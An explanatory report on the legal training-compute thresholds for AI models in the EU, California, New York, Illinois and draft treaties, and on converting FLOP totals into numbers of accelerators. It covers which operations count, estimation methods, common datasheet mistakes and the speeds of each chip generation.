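# How many AI chips it takes to reach 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP of training compute

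## What do training-compute thresholds count, and where do they lie?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. Several laws, and a larger number of proposals, use training compute to identify the models that lawmakers worry about most, and give developers extra duties when a model's training exceeds a set number of operations. These thresholds lie around 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). They are powers of ten, so a training run of 10^27 FLOP uses a hundred times as much compute as one of 10^25.

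Nobody can tell how many operations a training run has used by looking at a data centre. Inspectors, exporters and chip makers deal in chips and data centres, so applying a threshold from outside means converting operations into a number of chips running for a length of time. The conversion depends on how fast the chips work, which is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. FLOP/s relates to FLOP, the number of operations done, as kilometres per hour relates to kilometres. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, according to the European Commission's guidance to developers (2025). Working without pause at that speed, one H100 would need about 320 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

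Developers therefore use many chips at once. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic that AI models consist of. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. A cluster is a set of accelerators on a network fast enough for all of them to work on the same model, and a training run is one job of training a model on a cluster. The run adjusts the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, step by step. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict text or other data. Post-training includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts.

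### Why lawmakers count operations

Models have generally become more capable as developers trained them with more compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months and grown by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Ansari argues that compute is also suited to regulation because it is detectable (a large run needs a physical plant that draws a lot of power), excludable (governments can keep advanced chips from a buyer) and quantifiable. Training data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to detect, withhold or measure.

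The number of operations can also be estimated before training starts, because a developer has to plan the size of a run in advance, whereas tests can reveal dangerous abilities only once a model exists. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses this early estimate by defining a frontier developer to include anyone who has begun training and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold.

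No threshold in force is based on an experiment showing that it separates harmless models from harmful ones. Ansari lists the idea that the EU's threshold separates high-risk from lower-risk systems among the assumptions that lawmakers built in and never verified. California's lawmakers say in their findings that the purpose is to track the frontier of research without burdening smaller companies behind it, but they acknowledge that models from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk too. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

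The EU's lowest threshold is used to decide which models count as "general-purpose". The European Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP, then moved to 10^23 after a public consultation. To support this threshold, it estimated the training compute of eight existing models with roughly one billion parameters and got values from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23. This is a reasonable way to find out how much compute developers of such models were using, but it has no bearing on harm.

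The lack of a known amount of compute at which models become dangerous also explains why people who take thresholds seriously disagree about whether to raise or lower them. If a threshold is meant to mark the frontier, it has to rise as the frontier advances, and Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. But better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute, so a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of dangerous ability has to fall. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from this second view.

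### The lines in law and in draft agreements

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest threshold, 10^25 FLOP, of the laws discussed here that target the most advanced models. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models rather than by an absolute standard (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and then assess and reduce the model's risks. A provider can argue that its model should not be classified this way, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate models itself.

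These duties have applied since August 2025, with a longer deadline for models already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described the 10^25 FLOP threshold as a product of 2023 technology. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Rijo's account from October still gives the threshold as 10^25.

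California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26 operations. California's act is in force. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has been enacted and will apply from 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has also been enacted and will apply from the same date, except that the duties to write a risk framework and hire an auditor start in 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois statute as closely mirroring the other two, and all three define the threshold in almost the same words. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) whose training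 took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The threshold is part of the definition, so there is no presumption for a developer to rebut. Any developer over it must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The states' number has a federal precedent in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data), and it had a separate threshold for the speed of large clusters. The new administration revoked the order in January 2025. A 2026 executive order on a voluntary regime for frontier models gives no figure and leaves the matter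 to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU's 10^25, and far fewer models exceed it. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025. About a year later, Crowell & Moring wrote that only "a handful" were above 10^26.

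Draft international agreements go further than any of these laws, since they would forbid training above a certain size and not merely attach paperwork to it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four name a figure:

| Proposal (all 2025) | Prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given |
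| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) |

The Miotti and Aguirre drafts cap the speed of a cluster as well as training compute. The Scher draft requires monitoring of clusters faster than 16 H100s but does not cap speed at that level. The drafts are meant to prevent much the same catastrophe, but their limits on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would ban runs smaller than many that developers had already completed, leaving a margin for future algorithms, while a limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow models beyond nearly everything that existed when it was proposed.

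### Which operations go into the total

Developers use a great deal of compute on work that never ends up in the model they release, and the laws differ in how much of it they count. The EU's rules are more detailed. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes activities meant to improve a model before its release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. The three American statutes cover the subject in one sentence, which includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

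| Compute spent on | EU (10^25 line) | California, New York, Illinois (10^26 line) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | counts | counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | counts | counts |
| Synthetic data (training material that a model writes), if private | counts, discarded samples included | no rule |
| Synthetic data that is publicly accessible | exempt | no rule |
| Failed experiments whose results the developer discards | exempt | no rule |
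| Safety tests and other evaluations | exempt | no rule |
| Training a reward model (a second model that scores answers in reinforcement learning) | exempt | no rule |
| Training the parent model in distillation (teaching a new model from an existing one's output) | exempt | no rule |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | exempt | no rule |
| Integer operations | no explicit rule | count |

Compute used to generate private training data may still count toward the total, even though no rule addresses it. The American definition lists what the total "shall include", which reads like a minimum, so a state attorney general could argue that generating the data is part of the original run. A developer could answer that it is a separate activity that happens before the run. The definitions don't settle the question.

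The European Commission exempts experiments that help only through the lessons people draw from them, but it does not discuss a main training run that crashes halfway. Under its general rule, the compute used up to the last saved copy of the model should count if the developer resumes from that copy, because it contributes to the final parameters. Compute lost after that copy was saved should not count. The guidelines explicitly include the compute behind old parameters when a developer starts a new model from them or merges several models.

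Distillation is the largest gap in what the thresholds count. A developer can use more than 10^26 operations to train a parent model and then train a small, capable model on its output. In the EU, the parent's total does not count toward the small model's, except for the operations the parent uses to generate private training data. An earlier text from the New York State Legislature closed this gap by treating any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. It also had a cost test of $100 million, which covered only the final training run. The definition in the current act contains neither provision.

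The American texts count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The EU threshold is stated in floating-point operations. The Commission's instruction to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, means that a 16-bit operation counts the same as an 8-bit one, but it does not mention integers.

In the EU, a company that modifies somebody else's model itself becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For an original model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. In California and New York, the fine-tuned model may well be a frontier model, because its total includes the compute from the original training run. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used,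 or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold, so a firm that fine-tunes a very large open model for a week would seem not to be one.

An example shows how much these rules can change a model's compute total. Suppose a developer uses 7×10^25 operations for pre-training and 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning. Beforehand, it used another 2×10^25 to generate practice problems with an older in-house model, then discarded nine out of ten of them. It also used 3×10^25 on an early experiment that failed.

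Pre-training alone uses well under 10^26 FLOP. Adding reinforcement learning, as California requires, brings the total to 9×10^25. Also counting the practice problems, as the European rule does, raises it to 1.1×10^26. The total passes 10^26 only because it includes the rejected problems; with just the tenth that were kept, it would be 9.2×10^25. The Commission's rule excludes the failed experiment, which would have added more than all the practice problems combined.

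The status of this model in California therefore depends on a question that the statute leaves open. If every figure were ten times smaller, the developer would be near the EU's threshold instead. The total under the EU's rules would clearly be 1.1×10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to notify.

The rules are clear in principle, but the Commission accepts any method of estimation as long as the provider judges the result accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. If a provider reports 1.1×10^25 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from 7.7×10^24 to 1.43×10^25, a range wider than the amount of compute in dispute over practice problems. Developers also report their own figures, and Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of checking them, so outsiders have to estimate compute from the chips.

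## How is a compute total converted into a number of chips?

A chip's contribution to a training run is its working speed multiplied by the time it runs. Datasheets give only the peak speed, the most FLOP/s a chip can deliver in a given number format. Real runs fall well short of it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Engineers call the share of peak speed that goes into the operations the training mathematically requires model FLOP utilization (MFU), or just utilization. The number of chips is then

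chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × seconds)

The number of chips depends on the assumptions used, so the standard case for comparisons is a 90-day run at 40% utilization, based on the chip's peak 16-bit speed. This is the "dense" speed, which excludes sparsity, a feature that doubles the advertised figure. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, reports that leading training runs usually last two to four months and that language models typically reach 20% to 60% utilization, so the assumed run length and utilization are both in the middle of their ranges.

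Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds. For one H100, the calculation runs:

- 989×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 3.96×10^14 FLOP/s of useful work
- 3.96×10^14 FLOP/s × 7.776×10^6 seconds = 3.1×10^21 FLOP over the whole run
- 10^26 FLOP ÷ 3.1×10^21 FLOP per chip = about 32,500 chips

A total of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth as many chips, and 10^27 FLOP takes ten times as many.

Multiplying the number of chips by the 2,160 hours in 90 days gives about 70 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). This total doesn't depend on how long the run lasts, so on paper 65,000 H100s could do the same work in 45 days, or 8,000 in a year. Developers often publish chip-hours, which can be converted to total FLOP by multiplying them by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, the chip's peak FLOP per second and the utilization.

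The formula also gives a minimum number of chips. Even at 100% utilization, which nobody achieves, 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take 13,000 H100s. An inspector who finds only 10,000 can therefore rule out a 16-bit run of that size and length, whatever software the developer uses.

### Counting from the model instead

A developer can also estimate the total without looking at the hardware. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule for transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models:

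training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Most of a model's parameters are entries in large matrices. When a token passes through the model (the forward pass), the chip multiplies each entry by an input number and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. The backward pass then calculates how to change the parameters to improve the next prediction. For each matrix, this takes two more calculations of the same size, one to find how the error depends on the matrix's inputs and one to find how it depends on the matrix's parameters. The total is six operations per parameter for each token, which *MoRE* (2026) also splits as 2 + 2 + 2. A model with 400 billion parameters would therefore reach 10^26 FLOP after about 42 trillion tokens.

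The same reasoning applies to work other than ordinary training. Generating synthetic data takes about 2 operations per parameter and token, because it uses only the forward pass. Frozen parameters take 4 during fine-tuning, according to the Joint Research Centre. It puts one form of preference tuning at 8, because a second copy of the model also does a forward pass. For Tülu 405B, an open model, that stage used 150 million tokens and about 5×10^20 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the 4×10^25 FLOP used to train the original model.

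In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so the rule uses the number of active parameters, not the total. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates this number by dividing the parameters in the experts by the ratio of all experts to active ones, then adding the parameters that every token uses.

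Counting all of a model's parameters instead of only the active ones can greatly overstate its training compute. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 4.5×10^22 FLOP, but using all 16 billion would give 2.4×10^23 and wrongly place the model above the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

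The rule fails when training texts are very long. Transformers contain a step called attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones in the text, and this work involves no parameters. Its cost per token grows with the length of the text. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the ratio of attention work to parameter work is

text length in tokens ÷ (12 × model width)

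where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. For a model 8,000 wide, attention adds about 8% at 8,000 tokens and doubles the total at 96,000.

The simple rule has nevertheless worked well for models like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which did only about 5% of its training on very long texts. For that model, the Joint Research Centre gets 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the rule and 4.06×10^25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. But training for reasoning now often uses much longer texts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), on Nvidia's training software, gives an example where attention takes 69% of all operations at 64,000 tokens, compared with 10–15% for short texts. For a run entirely at that length, the simple rule would leave out more than two-thirds of the compute.

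Some models also use the same parameters several times per token by sending it through the same layers repeatedly. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) counts those layers again at each pass. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers and back, as Kaplan and colleagues did, causes a large error. This is because the table makes up much of a very small model, but the omission hardly matters at the scale of the legal thresholds.

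### The European Commission's two methods

The European Commission's guidelines of 2025 offer developers both methods. The "hardware-based approach" is the chip formula solved for the total:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N is the number of chips (many research papers use N for parameters instead), L is the duration in seconds, H is the peak speed and U is the utilization. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results. If the run uses a mixture of chip types, H is the average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type. In one of the guidelines' examples, training a language model took 370,000 H100-hours. At 989×10^12 FLOP/s and an assumed 50% utilization, that comes to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

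The "architecture-based approach" multiplies the number of full passes (forward and backward) by the operations in each. The guidelines give 6 × parameters × tokens as an approximation for some large dense transformers, where "dense" means that every parameter is active. The footnote defining "large" appears to contain a mistake. It requires the number of *parameters* to be well above a twelfth of the text length, but Kaplan and colleagues apply this condition to the model's *width*. Any language model meets the condition as the Commission states it, so the footnote doesn't identify texts that are too long for the approximation.

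Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, published a full calculation by the hardware-based approach. Their company, Thomson Reuters, took an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, and trained it further for legal and other professional work. They used Nvidia's B200, with a dense 16-bit peak speed of 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s, and calculated each stage separately:

| Stage | B200 chips | Days | Utilization | FLOP |
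|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.5×10^23 |
| Preference tuning (two stages) | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5.4×10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 240 | 2.7 | 35% | 4.3×10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 256 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.6×10^23 |
| Total | | | | 4.6×10^23 |

The chips in the reinforcement learning stages include 32 that only ran models to score the answers. The whole job took 87,842 chip-hours.

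Utilization is the weak point of this calculation. Chen and colleagues estimated it from the training of a smaller model, and their 85% is far above the 20–60% that the Joint Research Centre considers typical, possibly because they measured how much of the time the chips were busy. That measure is always at least as high as the share of peak speed that goes into useful operations. With 30% utilization for every stage, the total would be less than half as large. The second method could help settle this. Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion active parameters, so 2.5×10^23 FLOP would correspond to about 2.5 trillion tokens, or somewhat fewer if the texts were long. Chen and colleagues mention the parameter rule as a cross-check but report no result.

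None of this matters for the 10^25 threshold, because even the higher total is less than a twentieth of it. But that total covers only Thomson Reuters's own training. Under the Commission's rule on reused parameters, the cumulative total would also include the compute used to train the original Qwen model.

Both methods can be applied to EngGPT2. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report 235,000 GPU-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's older A100, with a peak speed of 312×10^12 FLOP/s per chip and 21% utilization. That gives 5.5×10^22 FLOP, about a fifth more than the 4.5×10^22 from the parameter rule. Rounding explains part of the gap, since their more exact figures imply about 3.2 billion active parameters.

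Such gaps are normal. The Joint Research Centre compared the two methods on 23 models and found that their estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It recommends the hardware-based approach for regulators, mainly because it is simple, covers any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal their model's design or dataset size. Cloud companies can also help confirm how many chips a developer used.

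### How errors multiply

The formula divides by speed, utilization and time, so doubling any of them halves the number of chips. Errors in different inputs multiply. Each row of this table changes the standard case for a 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP:

| Change | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| None | 32,500 |
| 180 days instead of 90 | 16,300 |
| 20% utilization instead of 40% | 65,000 |
| 60% utilization instead of 40% | 21,700 |
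| Peak speed with sparsity (a mistake) | 16,300 |
| 8-bit peak speed with sparsity (two mistakes) | 8,100 |
| The same two mistakes, and 60% utilization | 5,400 |

The last figure is a sixth of the standard one, even though 60% utilization is only optimistic and both speeds come from the manufacturer's datasheet. Errors can also cancel out, so someone who uses the speed with sparsity but assumes 20% utilization gets 32,500 chips and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

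The same errors have the opposite effect when an inspector estimates total compute from the number of chips. Using a peak speed that is twice the true figure doubles the estimated FLOP, and that mistake alone exceeds the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows.

### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to use the chip's speed with sparsity. NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 TFLOPS (trillion FLOP/s), with an asterisk. In a footnote to another edition, which has rounder numbers, NVIDIA (2024) explains that the marked figures are "shown with sparsity" and that the speeds without it are half as high. Sparsity works on models in which half of the parameters, in a fixed pattern, are zero. The chip skips the multiplications by zero, but the advertised speed includes them.

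Developers generally don't train this way, as Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He complains that the datasheet doesn't contain enough information to show that the figure needs halving.

Halving every speed on the datasheet can also give the wrong chip count. The H100's dense 16-bit speed is 989 TFLOPS, but the datasheet lists the same number, with an asterisk, as the speed with sparsity in TF32, a slower format. Someone who remembers 989, finds it there and halves it will end up with twice as many chips as necessary. Lockwood's table of H100 speeds avoids this problem by listing the dense and sparse figures side by side. The count also depends on the chip's version. The H100 on a PCIe card has a dense 16-bit speed of only about 756 TFLOPS, which raises the standard case from 32,500 chips to 42,500.

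Another mistake is to confuse FLOP, a total, with FLOP/s, a speed. They are easy to confuse because many papers write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed. Ciarfaglia and colleagues use both "TFLOPs" and "TFLOPS" within one paragraph. Kaplan and colleagues measure totals in "PF-days", the work done in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP. The Miotti draft limits both quantities, with a total of 10^27 FLOP and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, a cluster speed of 10^19 FLOP/s. Dividing the first limit by the second gives the time a cluster running at the speed limit would take to reach the total, about three years, but doesn't show which limit is stricter.

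A chip's speed also depends on the number format. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so its dense 8-bit speed is 1,979 TFLOPS, the same as its 16-bit speed with sparsity. A reader who sees only that figure can't tell whether the writer chose 8-bit training or forgot to halve the sparse 16-bit speed. Clark uses 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, and gets 34.7 million H100-hours for 10^26 FLOP. That is about half the 70 million of the standard case, and both figures are correct for their formats.

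H100-equivalents express the speed of any collection of chips as the number of H100s with the same peak speed. This is convenient for adding up different models of chip, but it makes it harder to notice that the result depends on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, and it counts as only 0.16 if its 16-bit speed is compared with the H100's 8-bit speed.

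The choice of comparison can decide whether a rule applies. The Scher draft's monitoring limit is "16 H100s", a phrase that could refer to either comparison. Sixty A100s are equivalent to 19 H100s by the first, which would put their owner above the limit, and to 9 or 10 by the second, which is well below it.

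## How fast is each generation of chips?

The dense 16-bit speed used in the standard case has risen 32-fold in nine years, from Nvidia's V100 in 2017 to its Rubin in 2026. The speeds below for AMD's chips and most of the data centre chips from the H100 to the GB300 come from *Chip Specifications* by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia, and the rest come from the makers' published specifications, except for Huawei, which has released only a roadmap with rounded figures.

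Speeds are for dense computation, in TFLOPS (trillion FLOP/s). A dash means the chip has no floating-point mode of that width. Link speed is the total speed of a chip's direct connections to its neighbours, adding both directions.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Link (GB/s) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | – | – | 16 or 32 GB | 300 | 300 W |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | – (624 integer) | – | 40 or 80 GB | 600 | 400 W |
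| H100 (2022) | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 GB | 900 | 700 W |
| H200 (2024) | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 GB | 900 | 700 W |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 GB | 1,800 | 1,000 W |
| GB200 (2024) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 186 GB | 1,800 | 1,200 W |
| B300 (2025) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 268 GB | 1,800 | 1,100 W |
| GB300 (2025) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 278 GB | 1,800 | 1,400 W |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 GB | 3,000 | not stated |
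| RTX 3090 (2020) | 71 | – (284 integer) | – | 24 GB | 112.5 | 350 W |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 165 | 330 | – | 24 GB | none | 450 W |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 210 | 419 | 1,676 | 32 GB | none | 575 W |
| Google TPU v6e (2024) | 918 | – (1,836 integer) | – | 32 GB | 800 | not stated |
| Google TPU v7 (2025) | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 192 GB | 1,200 | not stated |
| Amazon Trainium2 (2024) | 667 | 1,299 | – | 96 GB | 1,280 | not stated |
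| Amazon Trainium3 (2025) | 671 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 144 GB | 2,560 | not stated |
| AMD MI300X (2023) | 1,307 | 2,615 | – | 192 GB | 896 | 750 W |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 2,516 | 5,033 | 10,066 | 288 GB | 1,076 | 1,400 W |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | about 800 | – (integer only) | – | 128 GB | 784 | not stated |

The three RTX cards are gaming GPUs. Nvidia limits their matrix arithmetic to half speed when they keep running sums in 32 bits, as training normally requires, and the table gives that lower speed. The advertised figure for the RTX 5090 is 3,352 trillion operations per second, 16 times its dense 16-bit speed, because it assumes 4-bit numbers and sparsity. The RTX 4090 and 5090 have no direct link to other cards and exchange data through the computer's PCIe slots, at up to 64 and 128 GB/s respectively.

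### Variants, and what counts as one chip

Versions of the same chip can run at different speeds. The GB200 contains the same kind of GPU as the B200, but Nvidia mounts it in a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs with Grace processors and lets it draw more power, which makes it 11% faster. The H100 NVL, a card for ordinary servers, has a dense 16-bit speed of about 836 TFLOPS, half the speed Nvidia lists with sparsity.

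Some variants exist because of export rules. The H800, which Nvidia sold in China until October 2023, has the H100's arithmetic speed but a slower link between chips. Its successor there, the H20, is from the same "Hopper" generation as the H100 but reaches only 148 TFLOPS in 16-bit. Counting H20s as H100s overstates their speed almost sevenfold.

The word "chip" is ambiguous. A B200 package holds two dies (separately manufactured pieces of silicon), and a GB200 "superchip" holds two such packages. In late 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, spoke of 6 million GPUs from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that he was counting dies, so the number of packages was 3 million. A figure for "GPUs" could therefore be off by a factor of two, or by four if one party counts dies and the other counts superchips. All counts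 here are of packages.

Nvidia also changes how it presents speeds. The Blackwell datasheet from NVIDIA (2025) lists nearly all speeds with sparsity, including the B200's 16-bit speed of 4.5 petaFLOPS (4,500 TFLOPS). The Rubin page gives dense figures for training and a sparse figure only for 4-bit inference (running a finished model), so Rubin's 4 petaFLOPS is already dense and doesn't need halving. Journalists also mix up the two kinds of figure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 8-bit speeds of 4.5 petaFLOPS for the B200 and 10 for the B300, which makes the newer chip look more than twice as fast. The 4.5 is almost certainly dense and the 10 sparse, since SemiAnalysis gives both chips the same 8-bit speed.

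### What made each generation faster

The V100 was the first Nvidia chip with Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply two small blocks of numbers each clock cycle. Its 5,120 general-purpose units can each do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, or about 16 TFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic at 1.53 GHz. Its 640 Tensor Cores reach 125 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, about eight times as much.

For the next two generations, the counts in *H100 white paper* make it possible to take the gain apart. Dividing each chip's peak speed by its number of Tensor Cores and its clock rate gives the work that one core does per tick:

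- V100: 640 cores, 128 operations each, 1.53 GHz
- A100: 432 cores, 512 operations each, 1.41 GHz
- H100: 528 cores, about 1,024 operations each, roughly 1.8 GHz

The A100 is 2.5 times as fast as the V100, despite having fewer cores and a slower clock, because each core does four times as much work per clock cycle. Smaller transistors made this possible. The manufacturer, TSMC, moved from its "12 nm" process to "7 nm" (these are product names more than measurements), and the number of transistors rose from 21 billion to 54 billion, also about 2.5 times.

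The H100 has only 1.5 times as many transistors as the A100 but 3.2 times the 16-bit speed. Nvidia again doubled the work each core does per clock cycle, added cores and raised the clock speed by more than a quarter. Part of the gain came from increasing the chip's power limit from 400 W to 700 W.

The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit, mostly because it has two dies instead of one. Each die reaches 1,125 TFLOPS, only 14% more than an H100. Nvidia could not make the dies larger because they are already at the reticle limit, the largest area of silicon that chip-making machines can expose at once, and TSMC makes them with a refinement of the process it used for the H100. Nvidia therefore put two dies in one package and joined them with a 10 TB/s connection, so that software can use them as a single GPU.

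Rubin also has two dies, made on TSMC's 3 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The article gives it 336 billion transistors, compared with Blackwell's 208 billion. That is 1.6 times as many, and Rubin's 16-bit speed is also 1.6 times the GB200's.

### The gain from narrower formats

The circuit for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, and a number half as wide takes half the memory and half the time to move. Designers can therefore fit at least twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones into the same silicon. Nvidia introduced 8-bit floating point with the H100 and a 4-bit format with Blackwell, and advertisements tend to compare each new chip in its narrowest format with an old one in a wider format. Separating the two effects gives:

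| Step | Gain in 16-bit | Gain if each chip uses its narrowest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A100 to H100 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| H100 to B200 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| B200 to B300 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| B300 to Rubin | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| V100 to Rubin | 32 | 280 |

The second column of gains shows that designers have focused on speed at lower precision, but not whether a developer can train a good model in 8 or 4 bits. The B300 is no faster than the B200 in 16-bit, but its 4-bit speed is 50% higher. Nvidia made room for that partly by cutting 8-bit *integer* arithmetic, which Tom's Hardware lists as falling from 4.5 to 0.3 quadrillion operations per second.

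Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers multiplies Rubin's speed by 4.4, whereas halving the width of the numbers on the H100 and B200 only doubles their speed. NVIDIA projects that training a mixture-of-experts model of 10 trillion parameters will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as GB200 GPUs. Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at 16-bit, so most of that reduction must come from narrower formats, and some perhaps from faster memory and links.

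Epoch AI measures H100-equivalents in dense 8-bit speed because it believes that the major laboratories now train in 8-bit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that integer speeds are used for chips without 8-bit floating point, so an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, the same as in 16-bit. A Rubin chip equals 4.0 H100s in 16-bit and 8.8 in Epoch AI's measure, a bigger difference than for most older chips.

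### Why chip counts fall faster than power or cost

The next table shows what it takes to match the dense 16-bit speed of 1,000 H100s. The prices are Epoch AI's round figures of $12,000 for an A100 and $25,000 for an H100, and the midpoints of its ranges for the GB200 ($33,000 to $42,000) and GB300 ($38,000 to $49,000).

| Chip | Number | Power of the chips | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
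| A100 | 3,170 | 1.27 MW | $38 million |
| H100 | 1,000 | 0.70 MW | $25 million |
| GB200 | 396 | 0.47 MW | $15 million |
| GB300 | 396 | 0.55 MW | $17 million |

Between the A100 and the GB300, the number of chips needed falls by a factor of eight, while their total power and price fall by a factor of a little more than two. For a developer who trains in 16-bit, the GB300 is worse than the GB200 because it costs more and draws more power for the same speed.

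Much of the difference comes from packaging. An inspector would count two dies in one package as one chip, but they draw power like two and TSMC has to make both. Memory also adds to the price. Its share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's Venkat Somala, and Epoch AI estimates that the B300's extra 100 GB or so of memory adds about $6,000 to its price. Somala estimates that performance per dollar has still risen by about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation.

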